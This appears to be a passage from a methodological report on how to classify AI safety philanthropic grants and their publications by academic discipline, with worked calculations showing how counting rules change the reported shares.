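The method has more trouble with funders whose grantees are more varied. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems and between AI and people, publishes each grant's lead researcher, university, amount and year. Its first major grant was $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. At the time, the foundation's *Announcements* page listed Conitzer under Duke and Oxford, so a coder who looked up the lead researcher's employer would have started at the wrong university. The page directs prospective doctoral students to Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, but the laboratory works on the foundations of game theory, which a coder could equally well assign to economics or mathematics.

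The foundation gave another $500,000 to Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, for a project that combines psychology and computer science. A coder who records only one leader's field would assign the whole grant to that field. The grant is 18 per cent of the $2.72 million in the nine grants that the foundation had listed in US dollars by December 2024, so the choice of leader could change psychology's share of that money by 18 percentage points.

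Titles within a university can also mislead. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant to Aylin Caliskan, a co-director of the lab at the University of Washington. Coding by that affiliation would make it a policy grant, but the project investigates when and why language models show something like human motivated reasoning, a question for computer science or psychology.

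### Organisations with several disciplines

Think tanks and independent laboratories have no academic departments, and a single grant may pay for several kinds of specialist. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces an Open Philanthropy entry for $28.7 million over three years. The money is for a larger technical research team, a governance team and related costs, with no breakdown given. Most coders would put all of it under computer science. If only a tenth went to governance, that would be about $2.9 million, more than the Cooperative AI Foundation's nine dollar-denominated grants combined.

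Some entries in the list don't name a researcher to look up. For example, in 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 Swedish kronor to study the risks that interactions between AI agents might pose to international security. The institute might well have used someone with a technical background, even though the topic suggests international relations.

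Fellowship grants are hard to assign to a single discipline because each supports many people. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* payout report describes $305,000 for the PIBBSS Fellowship, a summer programme for interdisciplinary alignment research. The recipient's name begins with EA Switzerland, an effective altruism group, which doesn't indicate a discipline. To code the grant, an analyst would need a list of the fellows and their fields, and could then divide the money among them or treat it all as field-building.

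### Philosophers who do machine learning

Even when a grantee's training and current work are both on record, they may suggest different disciplines. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes Julia Karbing, a doctoral student in machine learning at Oxford with a background in economics and philosophy. She works on security and deception in systems with several AI agents. If discipline means method, the current programme is the better guide, because coding by first degree would count research that uses computer science methods as philosophy.

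A computer science affiliation can also hide sociotechnical work. A student whose supervisor cared about benchmarks told the interviewers for *Studying People to Study AI* that they planned to work sociotechnical questions into their doctorate while making it look like an ordinary AI research PhD. That student would count as a computer scientist on every measure in this section except self-description.

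Sophia Hatz's grant could be classified as political science or computer science. Hatz is an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala University, which suggests political science. But the Cooperative AI Foundation funded a project to define and measure the ability of AI systems to coerce, and measuring what a model can do is usually computer science. The choice depends on how Hatz measures coercion, which the grant entry doesn't explain.

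### Independent researchers

Independent researchers are the hardest to classify by discipline because they have no department and often no employer. Some write mainly for blogs, so a database of academic publications may contain little or nothing by them. An old degree may be the only evidence of their discipline, and it is weak evidence for people who taught themselves machine learning after studying something else.

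Dropping grants to independent researchers changes the result if their disciplines differ from those of academics. Suppose a portfolio has 60 grants to university researchers, 48 of them in computer science, and 40 to independent researchers, 20 of them in computer science. Coding only the university researchers would put computer science at 80 per cent, when its true share is 68. An analyst who coded the other 40 grants as "can't tell" would report a range of 48 to 88 per cent, which includes the true share but is too wide to be much use.

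## Grantees' publications and the venues they appear in

A finished paper shows which methods its authors used, so it can identify a grant's discipline when a job title or an old degree doesn't. For example, once Sophia Hatz publishes a measure of AI coercion, an analyst can read how it works. To classify grants this way, the analyst has to find the papers each grant paid for, then assign each paper to a discipline. Finding the papers is the harder step in AI safety, because the databases that link papers to funders work best for large public agencies.

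### From a grant to its papers

Most links between papers and funders begin with an acknowledgement, the line in which authors thank their funders. The publisher may copy the funder's name into the record it deposits with Crossref, where most academic publishers register their papers. OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, collects these records and matches the names to a list of about 45,000 funders. OpenAlex's *Funders* page warns that a small funder may be missing from the list and that an unusual version of a name may not match, and in either case the paper appears to have no funder.

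Publishers often leave the funder out of a publication's metadata. Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, checked 5,004 publications funded by the Dutch Research Council. In 2022 Crossref had some funding information for 67 per cent of them, but only 53 per cent named the council and 45 per cent had its correct identifier, the code that distinguishes it from bodies with similar names. By February 2026 OpenAlex had funding information for 78 per cent, about the same share as the commercial database Scopus. That figure counts information about any funder, so the share correctly linked to the council may be lower.

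Much of OpenAlex's recent improvement comes from software that extracts acknowledgements from the papers themselves. According to OpenAlex (2026), this produced 27 million funder links in the last quarter of 2025. But in the Dutch sample, the software had processed 78 per cent of the articles free on a publisher's website and only 7 per cent of those free only in a repository. This probably reduces coverage of AI safety, where the free copy is often a preprint on arXiv.

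A second test, in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026), compared the databases with the acknowledgements in samples of papers. OpenAlex had 64 per cent of the funders named there, and 95 per cent of the funders it listed were correct. It had every funder for only 42 per cent of the papers. The samples left out papers with no associated funder, which probably makes the databases look better than they are, but the test used a copy of OpenAlex from September 2025, before most of the new links were added.

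Neither test gives a separate figure for AI safety philanthropies, but there is good reason to expect worse results for the smaller ones. Dalsgaard and colleagues also tried to match 7.4 million different funder names to known organisations. They failed for 0.1 per cent of the names that occurred at least 1,000 times and for 73.5 per cent of those that occurred about ten times or fewer. Many rare names are odd spellings of large funders, but the name of a fund as small as the Long-Term Future Fund could easily be rare too.

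Even the largest safety funder is hard to trace, because its money reaches researchers under several names. According to its *Governance* page, Open Philanthropy recommends grants that other bodies award, including the Good Ventures Foundation, Open Philanthropy Advisors, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and various donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors hold at a charity. Open Philanthropy later became Coefficient Giving, and a researcher could reasonably acknowledge any of these names. OpenAlex doesn't record which funders belong together, so an analyst has to find all the names and add up their papers by hand.

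Funders can partly remedy this with little effort. OpenAlex's guide *Opening your research funding data* recommends that they register all their current and past names and tell grantees how to word their acknowledgements. It also invites them to share their grant records, without amounts if necessary.

Shared grant records would help a great deal, because OpenAlex links papers to grants and infers up to three topics for a grant. It has records of nearly 17 million grants, according to its *Awards* page. However, Kramer (2026), in *Open funding metadata*, lists 33 funders whose records OpenAlex took directly that spring. Most are national agencies, the only charities are Wellcome and the Gates Foundation, and none of the philanthropic safety funders in Manifund's bulletin is included.

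Many funders ask researchers to report their own papers. *After Researchfish*, by Harrison and Demes, reports that more than 90 funders, including British public agencies and research charities, relied on a service called Researchfish for this, and that it closes in July 2027. Open Philanthropy's public grant entries had no field for papers. They also had no grant numbers, so a paper's acknowledgements usually identify the funder but not the specific grant.

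An analyst can instead take a grantee's publication list and keep the papers that fall within a time window. This finds more papers but credits the grant with too many. For example, *Whose Safety?* cites a paper on safety benchmarks that Gabriel Mukobi wrote with 11 others. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, nine months after Mukobi finished the degree that the Long-Term Future Fund had supported. Any sensible window would include it, but a $40,680 grant for one student's tuition can't have paid for much of it.

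Searching for grantees' publications in several ways works better than relying on one. An OpenAlex search for the output of the Hakai Institute and the Tula Foundation combined funder records, authors' affiliations and mentions in the full text, and returned 1,684 candidates. The same approach would suit AI safety funders, but someone would have to read the results, because papers that only mention a funder, such as critiques of Open Philanthropy, would also match.

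The nearest worked example for AI is a study of company funding, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025). Gnewuch and Ruas used Scopus to find the funders of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Scopus listed 78,333 funder names. They classified the common names by hand and counted a rare name as a company only if it contained a company name they already had. For 2018 to 2022, they found company funding for 10 per cent of papers and public or non-profit funding for 51 per cent. They didn't separate philanthropies from governments, so the study gives no figure for philanthropic funding alone.

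Gnewuch and Ruas's data also show how much the method can miss. About 53 per cent of the machine learning papers had no recorded funder, and they treat their counts as lower bounds. Their version of Scopus didn't include NeurIPS. Still, an analyst could replace the list of companies with a list of safety funders, which is short enough to check by hand.

### From a paper to a discipline

The simplest way to code a paper is by its venue, the journal or conference where it appeared. An article in a philosophy journal is probably philosophy, and a paper at a machine learning conference is probably computer science. Venue coding is least reliable for conferences that invite several disciplines. For example, a 2020 paper that *Whose Safety?* classifies as AI safety draws on Indigenous epistemologies to argue about the control of advanced AI. It appeared at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society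 that the Association for Computing Machinery helps to run, so a coder who went by the organiser would file it under computer science.

Categories on arXiv are more specific than venues, and many papers have them. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 79 to 84 per cent of papers at three leading machine learning conferences have arXiv versions, depending on the conference and year. But arXiv has no category for law or political science. Papers on AI policy often go under "computers and society", a branch of its computer science section. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson used that category for *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which is about the policies of AI companies.

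Analysts then group the categories in ways that can hide such papers completely. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) includes "computers and society" in its list of machine learning categories. This may do little harm in a study of how researchers write, but anyone who reused the list to classify the publications in a grant portfolio would count Buhl and colleagues' policy paper as machine learning.

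The third option is to use the topics that a database assigns. OpenAlex's software gives each paper a topic, which belongs to a subfield and a broader field, and it makes errors as any classifier does. The labels also change. The *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that OpenAlex re-ran its topic model on 1.27 million works that had gained abstracts and cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works. Two analysts who downloaded the same grantees' papers a few months apart might therefore get different disciplinary shares, so they should at least record the download date.

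### Counts of safety papers

Some researchers count safety papers instead of grants. The three main studies don't record who funded the papers, so they describe the literature rather than any philanthropic portfolio. They also sort papers by topic, method or type of risk, not by academic discipline.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues, nine for machine learning, general AI or language processing and three for ethics, fairness or security. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831. They then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each paper by its title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 whose main topic was safety or ethics.

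Keywords determined whether a paper was on the safety or ethics side. Safety keywords alone matched 2,874 papers, ethics keywords alone matched 2,959, and 609 papers matched both. In the resulting network of authors, 83 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side. The split depends on some debatable choices, such as treating "explainability" as a safety keyword and "transparency" as mainly an ethics one.

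Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The search found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. But these papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, so recall is probably lower for other work. False matches were common (41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics), so they added the language model.

Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 91 per cent of them and the other with 94 per cent. The paper gives Cohen's kappa between the two people as 0.925. But they agreed with each other on 111 of the 120 decisions, or 0.925, so the reported figure is probably the plain agreement rate. If half of the papers belonged in the sample, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

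*Whose Safety?* uses a much narrower definition. Each paper gets exactly one of four classes:

- AI safety: aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.
- AI ethics: harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
- Reliability and explainability: robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models.
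- General machine learning: everything else.

A funder could appear to support a lot of safety research under one definition of safety and very little under another. *Whose Safety?* matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller's language model had labelled safety and found that 27 per cent were safety under its own, narrower definition. It classed another 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and 10 per cent as ethics. Both definitions are defensible. The broader one follows an older technical agenda that treats robustness as safety, and the narrower one follows the safety frameworks of AI companies.

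The narrower study covers 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences, also from 2020 to 2025. The number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282 while the total number of papers nearly tripled, so safety's share rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

A version of the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first screened every title and abstract, with instructions to classify doubtful papers as safety or ethics. It passed 3,172 safety papers to a second version of the model, which had a much longer prompt and kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other goal.

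To check the labels, the researchers ran a model from another family, Gemma 4, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of the screening decisions, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed on 85 per cent of decisions about whether safety or ethics was important enough to keep a paper, but kappa was only 0.46. The count of 2,182 depends on the second decision, where agreement was weaker. The growth is more certain, because the papers that passed the first screen show the same trend.

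One of the researchers then labelled all 131 disagreements by hand and agreed with the study's labels 73 per cent of the time. At the screening stage, the study's labels were right in only 12 of 30 disagreements. In the other 18, the study had kept a paper it should have dropped, though the second stage is meant to remove such papers. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain in the data.

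Both of these studies took their papers from conferences. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) instead searched Scopus and Web of Science, because those databases include journals from many disciplines. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations to and from 11 influential papers added 117 more.

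The two researchers screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and kept 383 papers. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't include a clear need for safe AI algorithms in their stated motivation, or were too specific to one application. The largest group of remaining papers concerns noise and outliers in data, and the most common contribution is an algorithm with an empirical test.

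Those results partly reflect the search and the exclusion rules. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, while an article on AI treaties might never mention a need for safe algorithms. The review does include philosophy and work on whether AI systems could be legal persons, so the rules didn't exclude all other disciplines. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concede that annotators' judgements bias the results somewhat, but think the effect is minimal with 383 papers. A large sample reduces random error but not a bias that affects every paper.

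### How the choice of venues settles the answer

A study that samples only machine learning conferences can't find articles in law reviews or philosophy journals, however good its classifier is. The table shows which kinds of publications each study could have found.

| Type of work | Roytburg and Miller | *Whose Safety?* | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-track paper at a machine learning conference | Yes | Yes | If indexed |
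| Workshop paper | Only if in the proceedings | No | If indexed |
| Article in a law or philosophy journal | No | No | If indexed |
| arXiv preprint | No | No | Only through citations |
| Forum post | No | No | No |

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let πᵢ be a discipline's true share of a portfolio's papers and cᵢ the fraction of its papers that the sample covers. Its observed share is then

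pᵢ = cᵢπᵢ / (c₁π₁ + c₂π₂ + … + cₖπₖ)

Suppose 60 per cent of the grantees' papers are computer science, 20 per cent are law and 20 per cent are philosophy. If a sample covers 80 per cent of the computer science papers and none of the others, computer science will make up 100 per cent of the sample, and adding more machine learning conferences can't change that. If journals are added so that the sample also covers 30 per cent of the law and philosophy papers, computer science falls to 80 per cent, which is still 20 percentage points too high.

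An analyst who knows the coverage can correct for it by dividing each discipline's count by its coverage, cᵢ. This doesn't work when coverage is zero, because the count is then zero too.

*Whose Safety?* places only 28 of its 2,182 safety papers (1.3 per cent) under technical governance and policy, including six on strategy and forecasting and one on the welfare of AI systems. This figure probably understates governance's share of AI safety research, because scholars of law and international relations publish mostly outside the ten conferences the study covers, and the study puts another 183 papers on governance and law in the ethics class.

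*Whose Safety?* leaves out workshops and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, so its choice of venues undercounts computer science. It would miss all three papers that Mukobi presented at NeurIPS workshops in 2023. It would probably also miss many results of Open Philanthropy's call for benchmark proposals, which accounted for a large part of the technical grants that Tom Barnes counted for 2024.

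Trends can mislead for similar reasons. Agent foundations had six conference papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent because the total grew. *Whose Safety?* reports these shares and says that the field "almost disappeared". Agent foundations researchers may also publish mostly elsewhere.

*Whose Safety?* codes papers by method, which is its most useful feature for counting disciplines. Among the safety papers, 94 per cent use automated metrics, 38 per cent analyse the inside of a model and about 1 per cent study people. The codebook also has labels for formal theory and for conceptual or legal analysis. An analyst who defines discipline by method could apply these labels directly to grantees' papers, without relying on the venue.

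### Work that publication counts miss

Some safety research is not published in journals or at conferences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion in parts of the field. When the Long-Term Future Fund paid Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn blog posts into an academic paper, the research was already public, but a count of publications would have missed it until the paper appeared. Such counts probably underrepresent agent foundations and other conceptual work more than experiments on language models, which conferences welcome.

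Publication counts can miss policy reports too. *Whose Safety?* bases its definition of safety partly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a preprint by Buhl and colleagues, but its own sample could not have included either. Think tanks write for officials, who need a prompt report more than a later journal article, so these counts will tend to understate political science and law.

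Philosophers and lawyers also write books. Roytburg and Miller trace the origins of AI safety partly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* (2014) with a university press. A sample of conference papers covering that year would miss the book. A database that covers books would include it but would normally count it as one publication, the same as a four-page workshop paper.

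Publication delays affect every discipline, but not equally. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review missed most of the recent growth because their search ended in November 2023, and 85 per cent of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* date from 2024 and 2025. The lag is longer for grants because the research has to be done first. Papers published in 2026 mostly reflect the smaller portfolios of earlier years and provide little information about the more than $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit this year.

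Machine learning conferences usually decide on papers within months, while economics and philosophy journals can take years. Counting only the first papers from any group of grants will therefore overstate computer science's share. Grouping papers by the year of the grant and waiting several years before comparing disciplines would reduce this error.

Papers with several funders are hard to assign to one portfolio. *AI Safety for Everyone* acknowledges a Schmidt Sciences grant that supported Kasirzadeh, a grant from Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, and a publicly funded doctoral centre that supported Gyevnar. Kasirzadeh works in philosophy and software departments and Gyevnar in informatics. An analyst could reasonably classify the Schmidt grant as either philosophy or computer science. A database may also record only one funder, which would then appear to have paid for the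 whole paper.

Counting papers also favours disciplines in which papers are cheap. The money for one study of people could produce more than 300 computational papers, based on costs that two researchers gave in interviews for *Studying People to Study AI*. Even if the difference in cost were only tenfold, a portfolio that split its money equally between two disciplines would get 91 per cent of its papers from the cheaper one.

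Other grants produce no papers. Some pay for training or events, some research fails, and general support may go to rent. Dropping these grants means using the rest to represent the whole portfolio. Suppose that grants with known papers account for 40 per cent of the money and that every one of those papers is computer science. A count based on publications would give computer science a 100 per cent share, but the papers show only that it received at least 40 per cent of the money. Even that assumes each grant paid only for work like its papers.

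## How counting rules change the shares

Two analysts can agree on the label for every grant in a portfolio and still publish different shares, because they also have to decide whether to count money or grants, how to treat one very large award, which year a four-year grant belongs to, and which grants to include in the total. Nine rows of public data are enough to show how much these choices can change the result.

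### Nine grants

The entries below are consecutive on Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants, date from around early 2025, and total $12,143,983. The funder's write-ups give a grant period for three of them.

| Entry | Amount | Period | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford, Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | 4 years | Governance |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), general support | $2,995,207 | Not stated | Governance |
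| Global Shield, policy advocacy | $2,320,000 | 2 years | Governance |
| University of Illinois, cryptography for AI audits | $615,000 | 2 years | Other |
| GovAI, field-building | $441,613 | Not stated | Governance |
| Institute for Security and Technology, chip export controls | $240,597 | Not stated | Other |
| Epoch, benchmark improvements | $70,000 | Not stated | Other |
| LLM Agents Hackathon, prizes | $20,000 | Not stated | Other |
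| SecureBio, dashboard of AI's biological capabilities | $18,548 | Not stated | Other |

The four governance entries make up 44 per cent of the total by count and 92 per cent by money. "Governance" here means a family of research agendas, not a discipline, because the entries don't show how many lawyers, political scientists or engineers the money pays for.

The example only illustrates the method. Its shares are not estimates for the funder's whole portfolio, because these rows are not a sample of it. Adding just the next entry on the list, $4,132,488 in general support for Epoch, would cut governance's share of the money to 69 per cent.

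Only the amount for Global Shield is in doubt. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield — Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* describes two grants totalling $2,320,000, but Good Ventures describes a single grant of $2,170,000 for the same work. The Good Ventures description may predate a second grant of $150,000. Using the lower figure changes governance's share of the money by only a tenth of a percentage point.

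The label for the chip grant is more debatable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*, the grant funds an investigation of why firms fail to comply with export controls on AI chips and a plan to enforce the controls better. This work is arguably governance too, and counting it that way raises governance's share of the money from 92 to 94 per cent, but its share of the entries from 44 to 56 per cent.

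### Money or grants

Grant size links the two kinds of share:

share of money = share of grants × (average grant in the category / average grant overall)

Governance's share of the money is about twice its share of the entries, because governance entries average $2.79 million and all nine entries average $1.35 million. The five non-governance entries average $193,000.

The gap can be even wider when an analyst combines funders. Coefficient Giving's 226 grants for 2025 were worth about $400 million by Manifund's summer count, while the 234 made through Manifund's own platform were worth about $6 million. In a portfolio of just these two funders, Manifund would have 51 per cent of the grants and 1.5 per cent of the money. A discipline that received many of Manifund's grants, which average about $26,000, could therefore have a large share of the portfolio's grants but very little of its money.

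A count of grants also depends on how the funder records them. Good Ventures describes GovAI's general support as two grants, and the hackathon entry covers six because each winner's prize of $2,500 or $5,000 is listed separately. With Global Shield's two, the nine entries contain 16 grants, of which six, or 38 per cent, are for governance.

An analyst might exclude small grants, as Candid does in its Foundation 1000, a research set of grants of $10,000 or more from 1,000 of the largest American funders. That threshold would remove all six prizes, leaving governance with six of the remaining ten grants, or 60 per cent, assuming that neither of the paired entries includes a grant below $10,000. Its share of the money would still be 92 per cent.

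For this reason, I think money is the better main measure of composition. The number of grants is still worth reporting, because a small field with one large grant differs from one with 20 modest grants.

### A single large grant

Shares of money have the opposite weakness, since one award can dominate them. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* records a $30 million grant in March 2017. By one count, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants came to $43.2 million that year, of which OpenAI received 69 per cent. The total was more than six times the $6.6 million of 2016, but without the OpenAI grant it would only have doubled, to $13.2 million.

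The effect on a discipline can be just as large. Suppose computer science received 70 per cent of the other $13.2 million. If the OpenAI grant also counts as computer science, the field's share is 91 per cent. In general, if a discipline has a share s of the money and one of its grants makes up a share w of the total, then removing that grant leaves it with

(s − w) / (1 − w)

The 91 per cent figure describes where the money went, while the 70 per cent figure is a better guide to the funder's other choices that year. An analyst who publishes only one of them should at least say how large the biggest grant was.

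A more thorough check is to remove each grant in turn. For the nine entries, governance keeps its majority of the money whichever grant is removed, with a share ranging from 86 per cent (without Oxford) to 97 per cent (without Illinois).

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of the OpenAI grant to come from its partnership with the organisation, rather than from the work that the money paid for. As part of that partnership, Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. The funded work was mostly technical AI research, so a tally of disciplines would naturally code the grant as computer science. But the resulting 91 per cent share for computer science shouldn't be read as a preference for that field over others, since the funder mainly aimed to influence safety and governance at OpenAI.

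### Grants that last several years

The grant to OpenAI was for $10 million a year over three years. An analyst can count all of it in 2017, when the funder made the decision, or spread it over the three years in which OpenAI was due to receive it. Spreading it reduces the 2017 total to $23.2 million and computer science's share from 91 to 83 per cent, and adds $10 million to each of the next two years. This calculation treats every other 2017 grant as lasting one year, which is unlikely, so a real tally would also have to spread any that ran longer.

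Among the nine entries, the longest known grant is also the largest. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* gives its period as four years, and Open Philanthropy gives two years for Illinois. Suppose an analyst divides the three grants with known periods by their length and treats the rest as lasting one year:

| | Full amounts | First year only |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $12.14 million | $6.61 million |
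| Oxford | 45% | 21% |
| GovAI, general support | 25% | 45% |
| All governance | 92% | 90% |

The share for governance hardly changes because long and short grants both have that label. If a coder had classified Oxford and GovAI under different disciplines, the two would have swapped places. The result also depends on a guess about how long GovAI's general support was meant to last. If it was for two years, GovAI's share of the first-year money would be 29 per cent instead of 45.

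Spreading a grant across years is easy when the funder records its length. For example, the Gates Foundation's *Board of Trustees of the University of Illinois* (2025) lists $500,000 over 23 months for software that digitizes handwritten mathematics. If the work began in November 2025, the month of the award, and spending is even, about $43,000 would be spent in 2025, $261,000 in 2026 and $196,000 in 2027. For Open Philanthropy's grants, analysts have to look for the length in the write-ups, which the newest grants lack.

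Counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded suits a study of the funder's decisions, while spreading it over its duration suits a study of the research under way in a given year. An analyst who spreads grants has to include the instalments for later years, because counting only the first year of each grant would understate the shares of disciplines with long grants.

Tax filings can also lead to double counting. funder-graph's *Methodology*, the guide to a dataset built from American tax returns, explains that private foundations list both the grants they paid and those they approved for future payment. Adding the two lists over several years counts a future instalment once when the foundation approves it and again when the foundation pays it. A $30 million grant paid in three equal yearly instalments would add up to at least $50 million.

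### General support

A general support grant may not have one clear discipline, even when its amount and year are settled. The usual options are to assign it to the organisation's main field, divide it among fields according to the organisation's spending, or leave it out.

Leaving out general support assumes that it goes to the same mix of fields as other grants. This would be fairly harmless for the nine entries, because governance's share of the money is 89 per cent without GovAI's general support. But general support often goes to established organisations, and if those are mostly technical laboratories, leaving it out will understate computer science's share.

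Dividing grants among disciplines according to how recipients spend the money would be more accurate, but organisations rarely publish these figures. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the laboratory's announcement of its 2025 funding, lists four uses: expanding the technical research team from 15 to more than 30 people, starting a technical governance team, setting up fellowships and internships, and running more workshops and other events. It doesn't give the cost of each.

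If a coder split the $30 million equally among its four uses instead of putting it all under computer science, technical research and governance would each get $7.5 million and field-building would get $15 million. I think the equal split is probably less accurate, though it looks more careful, because 15 extra researchers are likely to cost far more than one more workshop a year. Staff numbers would be a better basis for the split if FAR.AI published them for all four uses.

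When there isn't enough information to divide a grant, a separate row for general support is safest. For the nine entries, this gives 67 per cent to named governance projects, 25 per cent to general support and 8 per cent to everything else. Because GovAI works on governance, readers can add its general support grant to the governance share, or they can classify it differently.

### Field-building in or out

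Field-building usually has no discipline, so leaving it out of the total raises every discipline's share by the same proportion. If it makes up a fraction f of the money, each share is multiplied by 1 / (1 − f). This doesn't change the ranking of the disciplines, but it can change the trends. Suppose computer science always gets 75 per cent of a funder's research money, while field-building grows from 20 to 40 per cent of the total. Computer science's share of all the money then falls from 60 to 45 per cent.

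The calculation is different when field-building grants have labels of their own, as GovAI's does in the nine-grant example. The size of the effect then depends on how broadly the analyst defines field-building:

| What the analyst leaves out | Governance, by money | Governance, by entries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 44% |
| GovAI's field-building grant and the hackathon prizes | 92% | 43% |
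| Those two and Oxford | 85% | 33% |
| Those three and Global Shield | 76% | 20% |

Each row is defensible. The Oxford grant supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty, so it pays for training as well as research. Global Shield's work is advocacy, which is neither field-building nor research, so a tally meant to cover only research should exclude it. Readers of a table headed "excluding field-building" couldn't tell whether the Global Shield grant had been excluded.

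Some grants fund both training and research. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* describes a gift of $2.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He chose a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Without the budget for each, an analyst who counts just one of them has to guess how much of the gift to leave out.

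### Splitting one grant

A grant that belongs to several categories can count in full under each (whole counting), or the analyst can divide it so that the parts add up to one (fractional counting). With fractional counting, the share of category i is

pᵢ = Σ aᵍwᵍᵢ / Σ aᵍ

where aᵍ is the amount of grant g, wᵍᵢ is the part of it that goes to category i, and each grant's parts sum to 1.

The Oxford grant supports a programme in *technical* AI governance, whose researchers will do technical analysis that helps to govern AI. A coder could reasonably label the grant both technical and governance. For illustration, we count the Illinois, Epoch, hackathon and SecureBio entries as technical as well, and leave the chip grant under "other".

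| Rule for Oxford | Governance | Technical | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance only | 92% | 6% | 2% | 100% |
| Half to each | 70% | 28% | 2% | 100% |
| In full under both | 92% | 51% | 2% | 145% |
| In full under both, then scaled to 100% | 64% | 35% | 1% | 100% |

All four rows use the same amounts. Under the minimum and maximum method, governance's share would be 47 to 92 per cent, depending on whether Oxford counts towards it.

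Whole counting works for measuring how much money goes to grants that involve a subject. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* uses it, listing every grant the funder made "at least in part" for its effect on AI governance. But subtracting the total for these grants from the funder's AI spending doesn't give the technical part, because some of them may have had technical aims too. Rescaling whole counts to sum to 100 per cent doesn't fix this, because a grant with two labels still gets twice the weight of an equally large grant with one, which reduces the share credited to single-field grants.

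Fractional counting avoids that problem, but dividing a grant into equal parts is only a convention. Budgets or staff time would give better weights. Tom Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* avoided weights by putting mixed grants in a category called "Multiple". This makes the uncertainty visible, but it lowers the share of every agenda included in those grants.

The same choice comes up between cause areas. Global Shield's grants are for both AI and biosecurity, and they also appear in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* list. Adding the two lists without removing duplicates would count $2.32 million twice.

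One grant can require several of these decisions at once. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* describes a 2024 grant of $5,119,246 over three years to a British think tank, filed under both AI and biosecurity. The funder also promised to match up to about $4 million of the think tank's other fundraising. An analyst could defend counting $9.12 million for AI, by including the full grant and the full match, or $0.85 million, by leaving out the match, assigning half the grant to AI and counting only one year. The first figure is almost 11 times the second.

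### Diversity indices

The simplest single number for tracking whether a portfolio is becoming more varied is the Herfindahl index, H, which economists also use to measure market concentration. H is the sum of the squared shares, and its inverse, N, is the effective number of fields. H is also the probability that two dollars drawn at random from the portfolio belong to the same field.

Suppose a portfolio gives 80 per cent to computer science, 15 per cent to political science and 5 per cent to philosophy. Then

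H = 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665

and N is about 1.5. Now suppose another analyst divides the computer science money into four agendas with 20 per cent each, and leaves the other two fields alone:

H = 4 × 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.185

Splitting one category into four raises N to about 5.4, more than three times its previous value, although the portfolio itself hasn't changed. The new figure also mixes agendas with disciplines, so it isn't an effective number of either.

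Dividing a category always raises N, so two values are comparable only if they use the same categories. N also depends on whether shares are measured by money or by number of grants. With two categories, governance and everything else, the nine entries have an N of 1.2 by money and 2.0 by number.

A very large category limits how high N can go. In Barnes's tally of 2024 grants, evaluations and benchmarks received 68 per cent of the money. Splitting the other 32 per cent into more categories couldn't raise N above 1 / 0.68², or about 2.2, but splitting the evaluations category itself could raise it well above that.

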